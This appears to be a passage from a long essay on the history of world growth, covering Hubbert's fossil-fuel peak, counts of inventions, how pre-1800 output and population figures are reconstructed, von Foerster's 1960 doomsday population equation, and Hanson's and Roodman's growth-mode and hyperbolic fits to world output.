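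The decline is coming later than Hubbert expected. He thought world oil production would peak in about 2000 and doubted that American production would ever again exceed its 1970 level. Shale drilling has since raised American production well above that level, and the Energy Institute's review reports record world use of every major energy source in 2025, including fossil fuels. But an error of decades is barely visible on a chart that covers ten thousand years. Even if the middle 80% lasted six centuries, it would fill only 6% of the chart's width.

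A more serious limitation is that the spike shows only fossil fuel use, and total energy use may follow a different path. Hubbert's 1956 paper estimated that American rocks contained several hundred times as much energy in uranium as in fossil fuels, and predicted an era of energy use at least ten times greater than fossil fuels had made possible. By 1974 Hubbert considered nuclear power too dangerous and preferred solar power, which could also supply far more energy than people were using. Fossil fuels still provided 86% of the world's energy in 2025, so their replacement has barely begun, though renewable sources accounted for the largest part of that year's growth.

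Hubbert counted doublings to argue that growth itself must be brief. In an old story, a king agrees to put one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Hubbert calculated that filling all 64 squares would take about 2,000 times the world's annual wheat crop at the time. Starting with one American car and doubling the number 64 times would cover all the land on Earth with cars to a depth of a thousand miles. Hubbert concluded that nothing physical can double more than "a few tens" of times on Earth and that most of the possible doublings had already happened.

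The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't hold for energy use since industrialization began. By Balbi and Lingam's figures, world energy use has doubled about five times since 1800. After nine more doublings, waste heat would warm Earth by 6°C, and after about thirteen, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. At 2.3% growth a year, nine doublings take less than three centuries. Industrial-era growth in energy use would therefore be brief on Hubbert's chart even if people abandoned fossil fuels, but most of it could still lie ahead.

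### Counting inventions

Advances in science and technology also seem to be concentrated in recent centuries. Karnofsky points to *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, a history by Isaac Asimov that begins in 4 million BC. Of its 654 pages, 553 cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky also cites a data set of notable people, drawn from reference works and beginning in 800 BC, which has more than ten times as many entries for science after 1500 as before.

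Counts like these are biased towards the recent past, partly because nobody recorded who first made a fish hook or bred a better variety of barley, and many ancient writings have been lost. Authors also divide recent history more finely. One of Asimov's early entries is "fire", which covers many discoveries about lighting, keeping and using it, while a late one is "warm superconductivity", a single advance in one branch of physics. Recent work has also had less time to be forgotten. An author may give a page to a discovery from 1980 because they remember the excitement about it, even if nobody will think it important in 2300.

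Karnofsky concedes that reference works may have this bias but believes the overall picture is right. The data set has ten times as many entries after 1500 as from 800 BC to 1500, a period between four and five times as long, so it has more than 40 times as many per year. For bias to explain the whole difference, the reference works would have to omit at least 39 of every 40 earlier advances that deserved a place. That seems unlikely for written science but quite possible for the undocumented crafts of prehistory. The population also grew enormously, so a higher rate of discovery per year doesn't mean that each person became more inventive.

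The counts are also too coarse to date the acceleration or to show whether it has continued. Everything after 1500 falls into one group, which combines three centuries of slow economic growth with two of fast growth. Karnofsky suggests that the economy followed science with a delay. That is plausible, but the book would still have most of its pages after 1500 even if the pace of discovery had peaked in 1900.

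Comparing histories written at different times would give a fairer count. If a chronology from 1900 also gave most of its space to the preceding few centuries, and later authors dropped many of its recent entries, the difference would show how much of the concentration of entries in recent periods comes from the author's viewpoint. Counting only discoveries that historians still considered important a century later would treat old and new periods more equally, but it would leave out the past hundred years.

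Measuring how well a technology works avoids some of these problems, because the result doesn't depend on how many pages an author gives it. Murphy's chart of lighting covers several centuries, from candles through gas lamps and filament bulbs to LEDs, and compares the light each produces per watt. It shows a clear recent improvement, but also a limit that further gains of tenfold a century would reach before 2100. Lighting is only one technology, and Murphy chose it to illustrate limits. Similar measurements of a set of technologies selected in advance would be much better evidence about the pace of invention than the number of pages in Asimov's book.

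## How output and population before 1800 are estimated

Every value before about 1800 in the long charts of world output is a rough reconstruction. No government in 1500 measured even its own country's output. Most of the reconstructions in use go back to the same few guesses about how many people were alive.

### One early figure taken apart

Many analyses of long-run growth, including the one by AI Impacts, use the economist Bradford De Long's series, which goes back to one million BC. His *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) puts gross world product (GWP) in the year 1 at about $69 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 170 million people multiplied by an average income of $404 a year. The population figure comes from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and De Long worked out average income from the population figures.

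Between 1820 and the Second World War, a better-documented period, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier centuries, when people who could barely feed themselves would have raised more children if they had a little more to eat. Under this assumption, slow population growth implies low income. The calculation uses no data on wages, prices or harvests. In De Long's table, world income falls by a third between 1000 and 1300, from $494 to $331, only because population growth slows and then stops.

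The early output curve therefore mostly follows the population curve. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population in this series rises 106-fold and income per person rises only by about half, so population growth accounts for more than 90% of the rise in output on a logarithmic chart. De Long also gives a version that holds income per person constant until 1500, which makes the output and population curves exactly the same shape up to that date.

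De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), an expanded reprint from Equitable Growth, acknowledges that economists without data can "make data up out of thin air" from low population growth. The method is more reasonable than that phrase suggests. European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land and food, roughly doubled their numbers every generation, or about 2.5% a year. World population grew by 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so most people must have been very short of resources. Skeletons provide separate evidence. Men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches both today and before farming, and heights show no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial era. This evidence makes a large rise in average income before 1800 unlikely, but it isn't precise enough to show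 whether income in a given century was $350 or $500.

### The adjustment for new goods

De Long's preferred series puts income per person in the year 1 at $109 rather than $404, and GWP at $18.5 billion, because it adjusts for goods that did not exist in the past.

Standard estimates value what people produced long ago at recent prices. They treat $1,000 of income in 1800 as equal to $1,000 now, although nobody in 1800 could have spent it on antibiotics or a telephone. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods invented since 1800, which would mean that people can now choose from four times as many kinds. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods, so De Long multiplied the rise in income since 1800 by four. The effect on measured modern growth is large:

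| 1800 to 2000 | Without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person in 1800 | $722 | $195 |
| Income per person in 2000 | $6,103 | $6,539 |
| Total rise | 8.5-fold | 34-fold |
| Annual growth in income per person | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Annual growth in GWP | 2.1% | 2.8% |

De Long admits that the factor of four is somewhat arbitrary. He defends the general idea by imagining living on a modern income but buying only the kinds of goods made before 1800. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, replies that a fair test would also replace De Long's memories with those of someone who grew up in 1800 and would not miss what came later.

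The adjustment is also inconsistent, because it applies only after 1800, though iron tools, paper and spectacles were once new goods too. It cuts every earlier income by the same proportion and leaves growth rates before 1800 unchanged, so the method itself creates some of the extra contrast between modern and earlier growth. The unadjusted series still shows a contrast, with GWP growing by 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1800 and by 2.1% a year over the next two centuries.

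### Where the population figures come from

Most of the population figures trace back to the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 book by Richard Jones and Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases. Jones and McEvedy wrote that they "haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

| Series | Starts in | Source of the early population figures |
|---|---|---|
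| Deevey, 1960 | 1 million BC | Assumed inhabited area and density |
| McEvedy and Jones, 1978 | 400 BC | Their own estimates and earlier compilations |
| Kremer, 1993 | 1 million BC | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones |
| De Long, 1998 | 1 million BC | Kremer |
| Maddison, 2001 | AD 1 | Mostly McEvedy and Jones before 1500 |
| HYDE 3.2, 2017 | 10,000 BC | Mostly McEvedy and Jones |

The growth economist Charles Jones also takes his population figures from Kremer in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999). *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) starts from De Long's series but replaces the prehistoric populations with more recent estimates. The current chart at Our World in Data, updated in July 2026, runs from the year 1 to 2025. It combines modern official statistics with the 2023 and 2010 versions of Maddison's database, so a recent update to the chart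 doesn't imply new evidence about the Roman Empire.

Because of this copying, agreement between the series is weak evidence that they are right. Kremer checked the main results against three other sets of population estimates and got similar answers. But De Long noted that nearly all the published estimates are close to each other, and warned that this shows only that they agree. McEvedy and Jones adjusted their world totals with earlier estimates in mind.

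The oldest figures have the weakest basis. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tried to trace Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC and concluded that they ultimately derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's table has seven population estimates for that period, rising from 4 million to 100 million. An economist who fits a curve to them is therefore relying on one person's speculation rather than seven independent estimates.

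For still earlier dates, Kremer used a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who later described its treatment of the subject as "not very professional". Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that Deevey assumed both the area people lived in and their density within it had been rising for a million years, which builds accelerating growth into the result. Recent foragers have lived at lower densities in temperate regions than in the tropics, so density may well have fallen as people spread out of the tropics.

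The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, found that McEvedy and Jones often chose a round growth rate for a country and worked backwards, or borrowed the growth of a neighbouring country. In their figures, Afghanistan has exactly half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Their figures for Burma start in 400 BC, but the only sources they cite are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. In 35% of countries, population grows by the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000.

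Rounding adds further error. Portugal's estimated population rises 39%, from 900,000 in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, but the increase before rounding could have been anywhere from 19% to 58%.

These errors can change research results. McEvedy and Jones give figures for only 12 regions of Africa. The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian divided these figures among 47 modern countries for a 2011 study of how the potato affected population. When Guinnane removed the resulting figures, the potato's effect was no longer statistically significant.

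Guinnane mainly criticizes the estimates for individual countries, and errors in these would partly cancel out in a world total if they were independent. But where McEvedy and Jones applied one country's growth rate to another, an error in that rate affects both estimates. They also shaped the world total directly. They defended a low figure for the year 1, about 100 million below the usual estimate for 1000, because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they believed population had followed. Any estimate of the curve that uses this figure therefore partly reflects their assumption.

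Open Philanthropy notes that ancient China and Rome took censuses, so not all early figures are guesses. Historical demographers have improved many national estimates since 1978, but Federico and Tena-Junguito complain in *How many people on earth?* that much of this work has not reached the data sets economists normally use.

### What English records show

England has some of the best evidence on economic growth before industrialization because historians have compiled data on wages and population from records that go back to the thirteenth century. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses these data to estimate when English productivity began to rise. Its population figures come from village and manor records for the years before 1540, and from reconstructions based on births and deaths after that. Its main wage series is for unskilled building workers.

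Their method relies on the fixed supply of land. When more people work the same fields, each additional worker produces less, so wages fall. In its simplest form the relationship is

w = φ + a − αl,

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. The Black Death of 1348 provides an estimate of α, because it suddenly killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives α = 0.70, which means that a 10% fall in the number of workers raises wages by about 8%. With w, l and α known, what remains is productivity.

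Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and real wages rose substantially. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown over that period, the same number of workers would have earned more. After 1630, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict.

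Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero until about 1600. Their estimates for later periods depend on how much detail the model includes:

| Version of the model | Growth per decade, 1250–1600 | 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land becomes less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

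They prefer the last version. Coal-fired steam engines produced energy without using land to grow fuel and fodder, and in the model this is a change in the structure of the economy rather than higher productivity. The acceleration after 1810 appears in every version, though its size ranges from 3 to 15 percentage points a decade. The date of 1600 is less certain, since in the simplest version the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 60%.

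Other economists have reached different conclusions from English records. Gregory Clark's series, which uses wages, rents and returns on capital, shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per person grew slowly but steadily from 1270.

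Even the English estimate of zero productivity growth is consistent with very slow growth. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, which is well within the estimate's margin of error, even though the estimate uses three and a half centuries of unusually good records.

### How much the errors matter

HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, gives an estimated margin of error of 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC. It also gives a second set of margins twice as wide.

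Errors of this size are too small to change the conclusion that growth was slow in the distant past. About 900 million people were alive in 1800. If population had been growing by 1% a year until then, which Newberry gives as a typical rate since industrialization, the population in the year 800 would have been only 43,000, fewer than lived in a single large city at the time. Even if every ancient figure were wrong by a factor of three, the estimates would still show a large rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution.

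Population also probably grew faster under farming than under foraging. Kremer points out that errors in very old population figures have little effect on annual growth rates, because they are spread over long periods. Even a tenfold error in the population estimate for 300,000 BC would change average growth over the next 275,000 years by less than 0.001 percentage points a year. Newberry also cites a genetic study that found a fivefold increase in population growth after the invention of agriculture.

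Whether growth sped up during the farming era, before about 1500, is much harder to establish. In Kremer's figures, population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. But this increase depends on his estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. If the true number was 255 million, the growth rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, a slight slowdown. A correction of that size is well within HYDE's margin of error. Even uncorrected, Kremer's figures don't show a steady acceleration, since growth averages 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC and only 0.04% over the following thousand years.

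Garfinkel concludes that there is almost no evidence that modern growth continued a much older acceleration. In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But he thought that discarding them did little to favour sudden jumps over gradual acceleration, because growth has clearly sped up since 1500, a period with better evidence. They disagree about which curve best describes the whole record, and the population figures for the farming era are too uncertain to settle the question.

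## The 1960 population equation and what population did next

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) published the most famous curve for world population in *Doomsday*. They calculated that population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. A month before that date, world population was around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

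### The equation

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. In their account, people form coalitions, and eventually the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people.

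In symbols, they assumed a growth rate of a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. The population then follows N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant and t₀ is the singularity, which they called "doomsday". If k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to population, as in the simplest hyperbolic curve. The values that best fitted their data were

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

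with t as the year AD. On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. Population would double in 34 years from 1960, in five and a half years from 2016 and in about five months from the start of 2026.

The date 2026.87 falls on 13 or 14 November, but the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster searched the middle of that range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a *Science* news report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). That day was also his birthday. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the date a joke.

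The data were 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, mostly from encyclopedias, almanacs and official yearbooks. The authors left out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The remaining estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7%, a closer fit than such uncertain evidence justifies. For the year 1, the curve gives 95 million people, while Kremer's figure is 170 million.

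Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the equation backwards for fun. It put the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They explained that the equation's assumption that people communicate is meaningless that far back.

### How the forecast did

The published constants give the following populations, in billions:

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Annual growth rate on the curve |
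|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

For the first thirty years the forecast was too low. In 1987 the world had about 5.0 billion people, while the curve gave 4.7 billion. Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University wrote an article that year titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", listed in his bibliography *Papers on World Population*. Population began to fall behind the forecast in about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

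The real growth rate fell below the curve's rate long before population fell below the curve. Real growth peaked at just over 2% in 1963 and was below 1% by 2020, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The curve's growth rate was about 1.5% in 1963 and passed 2% in 1977, when the real rate was already below 2%. Population stayed above the curve for another fifteen years or so only because it had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s. The forecast therefore looked accurate in the early 1990s, even though real growth was about half the curve's rate.

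The forecast is too high even allowing for its stated margin of error. If the singularity came in 2032, the latest date in that range, the equation would still give about 33 billion people today.

### What the critics said

Demographers objected soon after publication. They argued, among other things, that population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is true, but the curve's doubling time doesn't fall below nine months until the spring of 2025, when the predicted population is about 120 billion.

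The article itself implies a stricter limit. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that halving the birth rate would stop growth, so there were about twice as many births as deaths. Even if nobody had died, growth would only have doubled, from about 2% to 4% a year. The curve's growth rate passes 2.5%, the rate among European settlers in the Americas, in 1987 and 4% in 2002. Population was therefore almost certain to leave the curve decades before the singularity.

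In 1962, the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted on Slashdot). The forecast did fail, but population totals took three decades to show it, longer than Dorn expected.

It is less clear how seriously the authors meant the forecast. The article's subtitle includes the condition "if it grows as it has grown", and the title of their 1962 reply to critics distinguished "projections" from "forecasts". A projection works out what would happen under stated assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. But they also wrote in the article that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is a forecast in the ordinary sense.

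The economist Javier Birchenall returned to the article in *Science* in October 2026 and called its failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) replied that Birchenall had missed the humour. Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster, and recalls that its aim was to persuade people to act on population growth before limited resources stopped it.

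The last part of the article supports Rocha. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature, by cutting the average family to just over two children. It mentions laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible methods. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance, so the proposed cut has happened. Some governments used compulsion, most notably China's, but the fall has been worldwide. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

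### Why growth slowed

The equation treats population growth as a single process, but the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and the two rates can change for different reasons. In the demographic transition, death rates fall as a society grows richer and birth rates fall later, so population grows fastest in between.

Much of the world was at this stage when the article appeared. Better medicine, sanitation and food had cut death rates, while birth rates were still high. The idea of coalitions explains this part of the transition quite well, because people learned from one another how to prevent disease and grow more food, but it doesn't explain why they later had fewer children. As countries grew richer and better connected, birth rates fell, and this outweighed the effect that von Foerster and colleagues had expected to speed up growth.

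Women now have on average one child fewer than they did in about 1990, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). In more than half of all countries and territories, the average is below 2.1 children per woman, the number that keeps a population constant in the long run. Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* counts 64 countries and territories whose populations had peaked by 2026. Total population keeps growing for decades after birth rates fall because earlier high birth rates left many young people who are still having children.

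### A new fit, with a peak in 2030

The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the population record in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using data from 10,000 BC to 2023. No single curve described the whole period. Population grew exponentially by roughly 0.04% a year until about 3000 BC, and then its growth slowly accelerated. If that acceleration had continued unchanged, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people. Around 1700, growth became about four times as fast for a given population, and population began to follow a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. After 2000, it fell below that curve as well.

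By this analysis, the 1960 equation describes about three centuries of growth, not twenty. The change around 1700 is more reliable than the shape of the earlier curve, which depends on HYDE's early figures. Yakovenko attributes the change to industrialization and fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, since growth in many things accelerated over those centuries.

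The new fit also shows how uncertain the date of a singularity can be. Using data up to 2000, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each fitted reasonably well with a slightly different value of k (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14). Even with forty more years of data, dates twenty years apart were still possible, so the 1960 margin of five and a half years was too narrow. That margin accounted for the scatter of the data around a curve of that shape, but not for the possibility that the shape was wrong.

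To avoid an infinite population, Yakovenko rounds off the curve near the singularity:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here C is about 263 billion, and population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 before falling to 5.8 billion by 2062. The formula matches the totals since 1700 well, but the world already has about 8.3 billion people, more than the predicted peak, and is still growing. However, the World Bank figures that Yakovenko used are slightly lower than the UN's. The formula also puts the fastest growth in 1998, at about 1.6% a year, whereas growth actually peaked at over 2% in 1963. As with the 1960 curve, the totals fit much better than the growth rates.

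The predicted decline is the least plausible part. World population would fall by 29% in 32 years, about twice the 14% that the UN expects over thirty years in countries whose populations have already peaked. The formula gives such a steep fall because it is symmetrical around 2030, with population falling afterwards exactly as fast as it rose before. It uses no information about births, deaths or people's ages.

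Yakovenko argues that growth had to slow once population was changing on the timescale of a human life. In the formula, population never grows fast enough to multiply by 2.7 in less than 64 years. But in the 1960s the world's population was growing at 2% a year, fast enough to do this in 50 years, so it had already passed that supposed limit. Yakovenko organized a conference on predictions of the end of the world, in Vienna on 12 and 13 November 2026. The topics in Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* include "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

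### Projections of a peak and a fall

The United Nations' 2024 projections are still the newest official ones. The UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier, partly because of lower birth rates in large countries, especially China. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

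The UN projects births and deaths for each country and age group, which gives it a large advantage over a curve fitted to totals. Most of the people who will be parents in the 2040s are already alive, so the UN can count them. Its assumptions about birth rates become more speculative later in the century, when most parents will be people who have not yet been born.

Other equations give very different futures. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, use a formula in which growth can speed up or slow down as population rises, and find that it switched from speeding up to slowing down around 1970. If the present pattern continues, their formula gives about 74 billion people in 2260, which they consider unsustainable. If a global crisis instead left the Earth able to support only 2 billion people, the formula has population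 halving by 2064. The halving mainly reflects the assumed limit, because a population of more than 8 billion must fall sharply if the Earth can support only 2 billion. Neither result is a reason to doubt the UN's projections for this century.

The economists Geruso and Spears look beyond 2100 and picture world population as a spike, with a steep rise and then a steep fall. Low birth rates alone would cause the fall. Suppose women eventually averaged 1.5 children each and a generation lasted 30 years. Each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, so population would halve roughly every 62 years. Starting from 10.3 billion in 2084, it would drop below 2 billion around 2230. The world would then have had more than 2 billion people for only about three centuries, about as long as Hubbert's fossil fuel spike.

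The width of the spike depends heavily on the birth rate. With 1.8 children per woman, population would stay above 2 billion until about 2400, and a lasting return to 2.1 would stop the decline. The spike therefore requires birth rates to stay low for centuries, and nobody can know whether they will. But this extrapolation is much more plausible than the one from 1960, because low birth rates are already common and it does not require any trend to accelerate.

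### How far the 1960 extrapolation really went

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their forecast by saying that it went only 4% beyond their last observation. This is about right in years, since the data covered almost two thousand years and 1958 was 69 years before the singularity. But the forecast required far more growth than the data contained. Population on the curve doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years. Just ten more doublings would have produced nearly 3 trillion people.

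They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These tests are weak because the "correct" date they were compared with came from the same equation. The tests show that the estimated date became more stable as the data improved, but not that population would keep following the curve until that date.

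The equation was more useful as a warning that the pattern had to end. Its deadline was much closer than the one in the atoms calculation, because no plausible birth rate could have kept population on the curve much beyond 2000. Population left the curve within about twenty years of the article's publication. The article had predicted that crowding would stop growth if people failed to control it, and said of its authors' great-great-grandchildren, "They will be squeezed to death." Instead, the growth rate began to fall three years after publication, without a worldwide catastrophe, as families had fewer children.

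## Curves fitted to the history of world output

Output could have stayed on a hyperbola for longer than population did, because an economy can keep accelerating without more people if each person produces more. Researchers have fitted the long record of output in two main ways. Hanson divides history into a few growth modes, while Roodman describes a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Extending either fit forward gives explosive growth this century, though much of that result comes from the choice of curve.

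### Three modes and a possible fourth

In Hanson's account, an economy changing modes has an old part that grows slowly and a new part that grows fast. The new part is too small to notice at first, but it eventually makes up most of the economy, and overall growth rises to its rate. The simplest version of this model adds the parts together, and matching the record takes four. One of the four, which doubles every 58 years, is hard to interpret. It seems to be needed only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

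Hanson therefore prefers a formula that allows both quick and slow transitions:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old part, y is the new part and a sets how sharp the change is. If a is 1, the parts simply add. If a is large, output follows whichever part is larger, so growth switches almost at once. If a is close to 0, growth drifts slowly from the old rate to the new one. The best-fitting value is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which makes sense because the two competed for land and workers. For the change to industry it is 0.094, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other. With this formula three modes are enough:

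| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the larger part | Speed-up over the mode before | Growth in output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250-fold | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140-fold | over 590-fold |

The "mode before" foraging is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson includes it because a human economy could not begin until an animal had a human-sized brain.

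The industrial doubling time looks too short, since it implies growth of about 11% a year, which the world economy has never reached. In this model the transition to industry is only half complete in 2020, when the old and new parts are equal. Growth that year should be midway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.5%, and still rising. The IMF estimated growth in 2025 at 3.4% in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), and at 3.5% in October. Part of the gap arises because Hanson's data include De Long's adjustment for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to modern growth. Even with that adjustment, growth is well short of 5.5%.

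Hanson projects the next mode by assuming that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In one illustration, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The date comes from a similar assumption, that the economy will grow about as much under industry as it did under earlier modes before a new mode replaces it. In the preferred model, comparing industry with farming and foraging gives 1976 and 1996, which had both passed when Hanson calculated them. Comparing it with brain growth gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives dates between 2067 and 2120. In May 2000 Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century.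 In the later version he changed this to "could see", and in its abstract he described the evidence as only weakly suggestive.

### How much two jumps can show

The caution is justified because the economic record contains only two jumps, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. If their sizes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as Hanson's method requires, the next jump has only a one-in-three chance of falling between them in size. Counting the step from brain growth to foraging as a third jump raises the chance that the next one falls within the range of the earlier ones to one in two. The true uncertainty is therefore much wider than the range from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, even if a new mode arrives and the method is sound.

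The sizes of the jumps also depend on the formula. In the four-part sum, industry doubles output every 15 years, and the past jumps imply that the next mode's doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which is very fast but below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data that ended in 1900. The four-part sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the 37-fold rise in the data. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it dated the transition to 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, however, and Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

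By 1900, however, the industrial mode was well under way, so a harder test is to apply the method in 1700, using Hanson's figures for the earlier modes. The two earlier speed-ups imply that the next doubling time would be four to six years. That is close to the fitted value for industry, but in Roodman's series output has never doubled in less than about 14 years. The predicted date would have been much less accurate, since industry would have arrived in the 3200s if farming had lasted for as many doublings as foraging.

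A sequence of modes can also end in a singularity. If each mode lasts for about eight doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before, the mode after industry lasts only a few months and the next one less than a day. Roodman points out that Hanson's approach produces superexponential growth if the pattern continues, even though it uses only exponentials. Choosing separate modes over a smooth curve does not by itself make an explosion less likely.

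### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

Roodman starts from the equation

growth rate = s·yᴮ

where y is GWP, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in the simplest hyperbola. Any value above 0 eventually gives infinite output.

Roodman's full model adds a small constant rate of decay and random shocks. A plague that halves output affects every later value, and so does an invention that comes a thousand years early. The model accounts for this by letting a shock change the size of the economy, which then changes its growth. Most earlier researchers had instead drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated each gap between the curve and an estimate as a separate error. Roodman checked the method on simulated histories in which the true value of B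 was known. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the method Kremer had used on population.

Roodman's preferred fit covers 10,000 BCE to 2019 and gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the one before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. The next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and so on. All the doublings after 2019 would together take about 41 years, which puts infinite output in 2060.

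The model's median date for an explosion, meaning infinite output, is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The date is this early because the equation bases growth on the size of the economy and does not separately account for recent growth rates. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted values of s and B give growth of about 7% a year, while actual growth was just under 3%. The projection therefore starts from a growth rate that the world has not reached and leaves out the slowest part of the acceleration.

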